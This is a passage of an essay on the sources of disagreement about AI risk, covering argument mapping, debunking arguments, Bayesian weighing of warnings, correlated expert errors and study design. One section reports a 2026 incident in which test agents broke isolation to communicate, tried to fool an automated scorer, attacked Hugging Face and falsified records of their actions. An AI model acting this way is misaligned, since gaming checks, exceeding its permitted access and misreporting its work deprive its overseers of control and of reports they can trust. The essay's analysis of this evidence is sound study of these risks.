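A third team worked from recorded conversations, so it could compare people who had never met. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analyzed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The team used language models to break 1,943 conclusions into the premises behind them, including some that the speaker had left unstated. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later comparison of arguments.

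Next, the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for premises that could not both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root disagreements were settled. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable. Their root disagreements are about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the history of inventing countermeasures is relevant when there is no second chance after a mistake.

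| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current fact | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Value judgment | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definition | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |

Current facts made up more than a third of the premises in the debate on existential risk, but only 19 percent of the root disagreements. Value judgments also made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. Value judgments mattered most in the debate about AI companions, where people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine is real, but that debate included too few speakers for a firm conclusion.

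Koçak and colleagues say that explanations based on culture and moral values would not predict this pattern. If they are right, people fear different things because they have different theories of how AI will develop, and better evidence could reduce their disagreement.

But cultural theory also covers disagreements about facts. Douglas's mourners all regretted the woman's death but disagreed about its cause. In Kahan's experiments, people with different politics interpreted the same table of numbers differently. Koçak and colleagues accept that they cannot say why speakers make the arguments they do. They identify where in the argument people disagree, but social position could still help explain why people find one premise more plausible than another.

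Their own supplement suggests that position matters. With topic held constant, an industry leader's odds of reaching an optimistic rather than a pessimistic conclusion were about 2.8 times an academic's, and the odds for technical staff in industry were about 2.5 times an academic's. Women on the podcast were less pessimistic than men, unlike women in most surveys, perhaps because the host invites men and women for different reasons. Nobody has yet checked whether the industry guests and the academics also relied on different causal premises, an analysis that would connect the two explanations.

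The comparison also leaves out how people choose which dangers to worry about, Douglas and Wildavsky's main subject. Koçak and colleagues paired only people who had drawn opposite conclusions about the same topic. If one guest worries about jobs and never mentions extinction, while another does the reverse, their threat models differ but their premises don't contradict each other, so the method would record no disagreement.

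### What an exchange can correct

These methods deal with misunderstanding fairly well. Participants in an adversarial collaboration can ask what an opponent means, and an outsider can use a list of premises to see when two people use a word differently. Delphi panelists can read each other's reasons but cannot ask about them, and some were still unsure in later rounds how to measure the harm they were rating. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the two camps in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about AI catastrophe, since eight weeks of discussion hardly changed either camp's views.

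Anonymity helps the Delphi method limit the influence of status and conformity. Panelists can change an answer without embarrassment, while participants in an adversarial collaboration may have to change their minds in front of their allies, which could deter some of them. Podcast guests speak under their own names to an audience that may include employers and investors. Delphi panelists can still see what the majority thinks, however, and may drift toward it.

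None of this corrects for who takes part. Suppose 80 panelists come from a community that rates a danger 4 out of 5, and 20 come from one that rates it 2. If feedback leads everyone to adopt the average, they will all agree on 3.6. With 50 people from each community, they would have agreed on 3.0. Both panels would be unanimous, and the difference would come entirely from who was invited. Reweighting the answers can help, but only if the underrepresented groups have some members on the panel.

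Discussion also does little to change assumptions that the organizers built into the questions. The Delphi questionnaire included the welfare of AI systems as a risk, but its scale of harm covered only harm to people, institutions, property and the environment. Several experts said they did not know how to answer, and the team left those ratings out of its main charts. The list of 24 risks also included regulation that is too weak but not regulation that is too strong, so a panelist who feared excessive regulation, as cultural theory expects individualists to, could not choose it as a top concern in any round.

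## How to correct for the position of the people judging

Neither debate nor anonymous voting corrects for who takes part. Other methods try to, but they are worth using only if where a belief comes from can be a reason to doubt it.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose an engineer at an AI company warns that agents may escape human control, and a critic replies that the company profits from such warnings. The critic may be right about the profits, but whether the warning is true doesn't depend on who made it. C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for a common version of this mistake, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and explain the cause of the error without first showing that there is one.

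Learning where a belief came from can be unsettling. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. Oxford philosophers of Cohen's generation mostly accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on the world. Harvard philosophers mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

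*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as anything that influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A job can provide both irrelevant influences and evidence. Someone at an AI company may fear rogue agents because their colleagues do, which is an irrelevant influence, or because the job gives them access to experiments in which models misbehaved, which is evidence. A survey that links the job to the fear can't show which of these explains the link.

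*You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives an example of a belief whose cause is also a good reason to hold it. White believes that a friend's baby is a boy, partly from remembering that the baby is called Owen. According to Vavova, White thinks that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because they reveal disagreement among intelligent people. Vavova replies that there can be reason to doubt a belief even if nobody disagrees with it, for instance because a dictator has brainwashed everyone. The same could be true of the official lists of AI risks, which agree partly because their authors read the same research.

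### When should people doubt their own beliefs?

Vavova imagines an experiment in which volunteers watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. One volunteer concludes that they do. The experimenters then reveal that hidden images in the video made half the volunteers misread the data, but they won't say which half. The volunteer cannot reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe they do, so I was in the other half," because that reply relies on the belief that is in doubt.

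Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. They do not first have to prove that they are reliable, which nobody could do without assuming something. By this rule, a safety researcher cannot defend their view by saying they were lucky to join a company that takes the danger seriously, and neither can a skeptical professor by saying they were lucky to train in a department that sees through the hype. Either could point to something outside the dispute, such as evidence that the other institution punishes dissent more harshly. Similarly, Cohen could have kept his belief if Harvard's leading philosopher had been very charismatic and Oxford's dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to be swayed by personality.

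Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues for a narrower rule, under which people should lose confidence in a belief only if what influenced it may have made them break their own standards of reasoning. Pilots who are short of oxygen reason badly without noticing, so a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then realizes that the plane is dangerously high, should doubt the calculation even if it contains no mistakes. But if Oxford and Harvard taught different standards, and their students applied them without error, Elga thinks the students could keep their beliefs. Learning that a coin toss had decided which standards they were taught would only remind them that anyone's standards might be wrong.

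Like these students, the two camps that argued about AI catastrophe for eight weeks disagreed about what counts as a good reason. If each applied its own standard correctly, Elga's rule would let both carry on as before.

Schechter objects in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that people also need some explanation of why their standards would be right. Believing that a god picked your standards by tossing coins is more disturbing than believing that a benevolent god gave you the correct ones, although you can't independently prove them correct in either case. The coin tosses give you no explanation of why you would be right, and Schechter thinks this is often a reason to be less confident. This rule seems more useful for AI because outsiders can check the explanations. Superforecasters can point to their record, and safety researchers can point to misbehavior that theorists predicted before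 anyone observed it.

In many cases the right response is to investigate. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that learning about the influence can still be a reason to investigate further. Most links between social position and fears about AI are probably gray cases, since they are modest and have several possible causes. An engineer who notices that all their colleagues share their fear could read the best skeptics before deciding whether to drop it.

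### What a warning is worth

Outsiders can ask whether someone would have held the same belief if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is serious, and then hears a company's researchers warn about it. If the researchers would give the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is serious and 30 percent of the time when it is not, the warning is three times as likely when the danger is serious. The outsider's odds therefore rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43 percent.

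Now suppose the company hires only people who already hold this fear, so its researchers would give the warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is serious. The warning is then uninformative, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 20 percent. Lowering it would make sense only if people gave the warning more often when the danger was not serious, but critics who expose a motive often treat the claim as refuted.

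A warning is stronger evidence when it goes against the interest of the person giving it. If a company loses money by admitting a danger, it might admit it 40 percent of the time when the danger is serious and 5 percent of the time when it is not. An admission would then raise an outsider's estimate that the danger is serious from 20 to 67 percent. This is hard to apply to AI companies because people disagree about whether such warnings are in the companies' interest.

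### The same test for people who dismiss a threat

People who dismiss a danger have social positions too, but each side in the AI debate tends to attribute the other's views to money, status or upbringing, and its own to the facts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, the sociologists Karl Mannheim and Robert Merton exempted natural science from the social influences they saw in other beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan wanted sociologists to explain a belief only if its rational merits could not explain it. In the 1970s, David Bloor and Barry Barnes at Edinburgh rejected this approach in what Bloor called the Strong Programme.

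In *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, Freedman (2005) sets out the Strong Programme's four principles. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs (causality), whether the beliefs are true or false (impartiality), use the same types of cause to explain both (symmetry), and apply their methods to sociology itself (reflexivity). By these principles, a critic who attributes the fear of rogue agents to Silicon Valley culture should also ask what makes other people unafraid, and what led the critic to that explanation. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) takes up the same problem for anyone who discounts other people as biased.

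Freedman objects to the symmetry principle. Even if societies invent their own standards of good reasoning, a belief formed by following those standards has a different kind of cause from one that comes from a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Treating these causes as the same kind would hide the difference that matters most to anyone deciding what to believe.

A moderate version of symmetry avoids this problem. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes Bloor himself accepting that "other types of causes apart from social ones" help to produce beliefs. Researchers can therefore ask both sides the same questions, such as what evidence they have seen, who pays them and what they would lose by changing their minds, without expecting the same answers. A symmetrical study of Galileo and his opponents could still find that Galileo believed the moon had mountains because he had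 seen them through a telescope.

### What the 2026 break-ins can settle

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

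The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

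This is evidence about rogue agents regardless of who first feared them or why. It should matter most to people who see AI as a controllable tool, because the agents cooperated, deceived and broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. It only partly fits the definition of a rogue-agent threat, because the agents pursued aims that OpenAI did not intend but were trying to fool a scorer rather than people who wanted to correct them.

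Even good evidence may not bring opponents together quickly. Suppose a worried researcher sees a 50 percent chance that capable agents will often behave like this unless someone finds a fix, and a skeptic sees a 5 percent chance. Both think the incident was ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The researcher should then move to 91 percent and the skeptic to 34 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 45 to 57 points. A second incident, equally strong as evidence and independent of the first, would bring them to 99 and 84 percent. If the incidents had a common cause, such as the same flaw in the test, the second would add less.

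The skeptic might also dispute the factor of ten, arguing that agents would probably do something like this anyway if they were trained to hack, given impossible tasks and badly isolated. An economist might ask, as with the Uber crash, whether competition had made the company careless.

Much is still undecided. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for a full investigation of such incidents include whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The incident also cannot show how likely a takeover is, or whether rogue agents are a bigger danger than misuse or concentrated power.

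### Ten colleagues can count as two

Where direct evidence runs out, people rely on expert judgment, and experts who share a social position may make the same errors. Suppose ten colleagues each estimate the chance of some harm, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, or a variance of 400. If the errors correlate at 0.5, half of that variance comes from an error they all share, perhaps because they read the same reports, and the other half comes from individual errors. Averaging the estimates cuts the individual part from 200 to 20 but leaves the shared part at 200. The average therefore has an error variance of 220, compared with 40 if the errors were independent.

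If the errors of *n* judges correlate at ρ, together they provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, ten colleagues are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent judges. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9, and no number of colleagues is equivalent to more than 2.

| Panel | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| 10 colleagues | 1.8 |
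| 20 colleagues | 1.9 |
| 10 colleagues and 5 outsiders, each group weighted equally | 3.5 |

The last row assumes that the outsiders are as accurate as the colleagues, and that the outsiders' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another but not with the colleagues' errors. Under these assumptions, adding five outsiders helps far more than adding ten more colleagues.

Adding outsiders helps only if they know something about the subject. If their errors had a standard deviation of 40 points instead of 20, the combined average would have an error variance of 295, compared with 220 for the colleagues alone. Agreement also isn't enough to measure how correlated people's errors are. Ten mathematicians who accept the same proof agree because they are right. Measuring correlated errors requires questions with known answers, and the most important questions about AI do not have them yet.

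### Reweighting and false balance

A survey can contain too many people from one position. Suppose 70 staff at AI laboratories attribute, on average, 50 percent of the danger from AI to rogue agents, and 30 people who work elsewhere attribute 20 percent. The raw average is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20, or 41 percent. Weighting the two groups equally gives 35 percent.

We can't choose between these figures without knowing who is better informed. If the laboratory staff have seen evidence the others haven't, the best estimate may be close to 50. If they took their jobs because they already had the fear, it may be closer to 20. Pollsters can reweight a sample of voters because they want to know what the whole electorate thinks and they know its makeup. Here the aim is to find out what is true, and no census gives the right mix of experts.

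Equal weighting also depends on how the researcher draws the groups. If the 30 outsiders consist of 15 academics and 15 officials who all say 20 percent, counting them as two groups lowers the overall average from 35 to 30 percent, although nobody has changed their answer. It is more honest to publish each group's answers separately and show how the average changes under different weights.

Equal weighting can at worst create false balance, making a weak minority view look as well supported as a strong majority view. If 95 scientists put a claim at 90 percent and 5 put it at 10 percent, the raw average is 86 percent, but weighting the two camps equally gives 50 percent. This objection is serious when independent evidence has largely settled a question. Evidence has not settled the relative importance of the three families of AI threat, but it can settle narrower questions. For example, after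 July 2026, the view that AI agents never break into outside systems uninstructed no longer deserves equal weight.

### Track records and declared interests

One way to choose weights is to score experts on questions whose answers become known. The Brier score squares the difference between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. On the tournament question about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists' forecast of 8.6 percent would score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

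Scoring forecasts rewards accuracy regardless of a person's employer or politics, which makes it the fairest of these methods. But it favors threats that produce quick, countable results. A forecaster can build a track record on cyberattacks within a year, while the concentration of power may take decades, and people will disagree about whether it has happened.

An easier correction is for investigators to disclose their ties to the companies they assess. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, that its own work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions. Two of the three investigators were METR staff, and the third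 was a contractor. One of the staff, Ajeya Cotra, had hoped years earlier that companies would spot dangerous trends through testing.

Disclosures about the people judging help readers see where pressure might have affected the report, but not how much, so a reader who discounts the findings by half is guessing. Disclosure can also encourage the genetic fallacy by giving opponents a reason to stop reading. Most disclosure rules cover money, but field, friends and reputation may influence people as much. Survey researchers could make better use of this information by publishing anonymous answers with each person's employer, field and funding, so that others can test whether these affected the answers.

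### Starting from other positions

Researchers are ordinarily considered objective if they keep their interests out of their analysis. The feminist philosopher Sandra Harding thought this standard too weak, because it cannot remove assumptions that everyone in a research community shares and therefore nobody notices. She proposed "strong objectivity", in which researchers start from the lives of people outside the community, especially those with little power, and examine their own position as critically as their data. Her proposal is part of standpoint theory, according to which people lower in a hierarchy can learn things about it that those at the top have little reason to see.

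Warehouse workers scheduled by software may understand its effects better than its designers do, but surveys of experts leave out such people almost entirely. This is the best argument for bringing new people into the AI debate, because it concerns what they know as well as what is fair to them.

The argument that some social positions give a better view of a threat is stronger for some threats than others. Experience of a biased benefits system is evidence about present institutions, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so no social position offers a good view of it. People in the same position also disagree, and someone must decide who speaks for them. Standpoint theorists usually answer that people achieve a standpoint through shared reflection and struggle, and do not get one automatically by being poor or female. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell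 whose insight to trust, and what people report from any position still needs checking.

### Policies for several worldviews

Marco Verweij and the cultural theorist Michael Thompson apply a similar idea to policy. They recommend "clumsy solutions", in which hierarchists, egalitarians and individualists each get some of what they want. They argue that people with each worldview notice dangers that the others miss, so a policy based on only one worldview will fail when the neglected dangers appear.

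A clumsy policy for a powerful AI agent might require government tests before release, as hierarchists would want. It could let independent investigators publish their findings and give workers a say over whether their employer uses the agent, which would appeal to egalitarians. It could also make developers buy liability insurance, with lower premiums for safer companies, which individualists might accept more readily than a ban.

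An advantage of such a policy is that nobody has to settle first whose fears are right. But a compromise can fail against a threat that needs one decisive measure. Insurance, for example, works well for fraud but badly for a takeover, because nobody would be left to pay claims. The method also assumes that each worldview is partly right about every problem. If one is simply wrong about a danger, giving it a third of the policy is another form of false balance. The strongest group in the negotiation may also get most of what it wants, and fatalists would probably not take part.

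### Separating evidence from values

Barke and colleagues separated factual judgments from value judgments by asking scientists first which radiation model was true and then which one regulators should assume. AI surveys could do the same. Suppose two experts agree that a $10 billion safeguard would prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 2 percent chance of happening. One values avoiding the disaster at $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth $20 billion, twice its cost. The other values it at $300 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $6 billion, less than it costs. If a survey asked only whether the threat is serious enough to act on, their different answers would look like a disagreement about the evidence.

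Facts and values can never be completely separated. How much evidence is enough to call a model safe depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Values also influence which dangers scientists study, and therefore what evidence exists. Kahan's experiments suggest that people's values affect how they read the evidence, in which case asking about facts and values separately on a form will not keep them apart. And if Koçak and colleagues are right that only 11 percent of the root disagreements about existential risk concern values, setting those aside would leave most of the dispute. The method is still worth using because it takes almost no effort and shows which kind of disagreement people have.

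### A study that could test the thesis

All these corrections would work better if researchers knew how much position matters and why. A study could recruit students and researchers from AI, security, economics, law and philosophy, and question them every year. It would first ask them to name what worries them most about AI. Everyone would then divide 100 points of concern among the same 12 precisely described threats, four from each family. The fixed total would keep differences in how much people worry overall from affecting the comparison. The study would also ask how likely and severe each threat is, who would be to blame and what should be done.

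The study would measure position, including whether a person owns shares in an AI company, separately from worldview. It could measure the grid and group of each workplace with a few questions, such as who sets people's tasks and how many of their friends are colleagues. The worldview questions should not mention technology or regulation, so that they do not contain the answers they are meant to predict.

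The most informative participants would be those who change jobs. Suppose university researchers who later join AI companies give rogue agents an average of 30 points before they move, and those who stay give 20. Two years after the move, the averages are 42 and 26. The original 10-point gap is due to selection, since it existed before anyone moved. The gap then grew by 6 points, which could come from new colleagues, financial interest or better information. Comparing movers with and without shares would help identify the effect of financial interest, and showing everyone the same unpublished test results would help identify the effect of information.

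The study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point effect, assuming that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. If one in ten university researchers moved to an AI company each year, the study would have to follow about 650 of them for three years to include about 175 who move, and it would have to start with more to allow for dropouts.

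People may also change jobs because they have already changed their minds. Researchers could detect this by surveying people several times before each move, since their answers would start to shift while they were still in the old job. If an incident like the attack on Hugging Face happened between two surveys, researchers could also compare how people in different positions responded to the same news.

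A lottery would be better still. When a fellowship in AI safety or policy has more good applicants than places, the organizers could choose among them at random and survey the winners and losers for several years. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so any lasting difference in their fears would be an effect of the fellowship. This would come close to Kahan's idea of moving people between settings at random.
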